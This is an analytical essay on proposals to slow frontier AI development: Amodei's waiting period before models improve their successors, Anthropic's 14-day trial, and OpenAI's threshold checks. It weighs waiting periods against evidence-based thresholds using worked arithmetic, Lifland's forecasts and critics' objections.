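A report that arrives after the next model's release comes too late to improve that model. The time to report and correct failures is shrinking because companies increasingly use AI models to develop later ones. METR found that using AI this way was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

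In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down now that models show the failures that matter, because researchers could put an extra year or two to good use. Amodei adds that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models were then too weak to show those failures.

Amodei's November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes a law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and pacing of the most advanced models. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. A government agency could extend the wait.

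Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It has also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the delay allowed the company to move staff to security work, and that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because research continues with the older model. Suppose a company's current model doubles the speed of its research and the new one would triple it. During a 14-day wait, the company does 28 days' worth of unaided work instead of 42. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 14 days of work in just under five days. A 90-day wait would delay it by 30 days.

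Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimated the effects with a more detailed model. A wait of 60 to 90 days on every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to five months. A 14-day wait over the same period would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay in pre-training would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is a little low. These are all medians of very uncertain forecasts.

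A waiting period gives people time to learn from a failure only if they find it soon enough. Suppose a developer takes 20 days to notice a fault in a new model, 16 to trace the cause and 30 to repair and test it. The repair is ready after 66 days, which is within a 90-day wait but too late for a 14-day or 60-day one. Some failures take far longer to find. Anthropic discovered one of its security incidents about seven months after it happened, so none of these waits would have been long enough.

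The waiting period also restricts only one use of the model, so the developer could still sell it to millions of customers on the first day. A staged release during the wait would limit the spread of faults more than the wait alone.

### Waiting for time or for evidence

OpenAI published a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each of a series of thresholds, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI suggests measuring progress partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, but it has not specified the threshold or how a developer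 would pass the check. *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, which OpenAI published in September, had also called for common incident-reporting protocols.

A fixed wait is easy to verify, but it ends whether or not anyone has learned anything. A threshold with a safety condition holds developers back until they have the evidence, but everyone must first agree on what evidence is good enough. If Cotra is right that the methods are still immature, developers could argue about that for years or settle for a test that is easy to pass. Lifland prefers to limit the computing power companies use for AI research, which does not depend on anyone's judgement of a model's safety. A combined approach could set a minimum wait for every new model and a longer one when assessors have unanswered questions.

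Critics object that slowing down suits the companies that propose it. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), written about an earlier call by Anthropic, calls it "pretty convenient" for a business whose revenue would continue while its competitors stopped. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that this call came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public. Self-interest is a reason to look closely at the details of a proposal, though it does not make the proposal wrong, and Anthropic has accepted some delay of its own. The Straits Times attributes the gap between the 14 days that Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 that Amodei recommends for everyone to investor pressure.

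Rules can also entrench the leading companies. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would let developers work on safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A smaller competitor might reasonably take this to mean that the leaders would stay ahead. The cost of audits and assessors could also drive out small companies, as Wildavsky warned of precaution in general. Waiting periods that apply only to frontier models would avoid much of this, because companies that are behind could keep working. Incident reporting costs even less, at least for a company that already keeps records.

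The hardest problem is a rival that does not slow down. In Scientific American, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa put the chance of a slowdown at zero because "Elon Musk would never slow down", even leaving China aside. OpenAI acknowledges that a company can lose ground by holding back alone, so its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for government intervention and joint action by the leading developers. Amodei points out that some coordination between companies is legally difficult without government support.

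Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and therefore favours an immediate pause followed by negotiations for an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks even the proposed slowdown is far too small. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a car driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Anthropic offering to slow down to 85 km/h.
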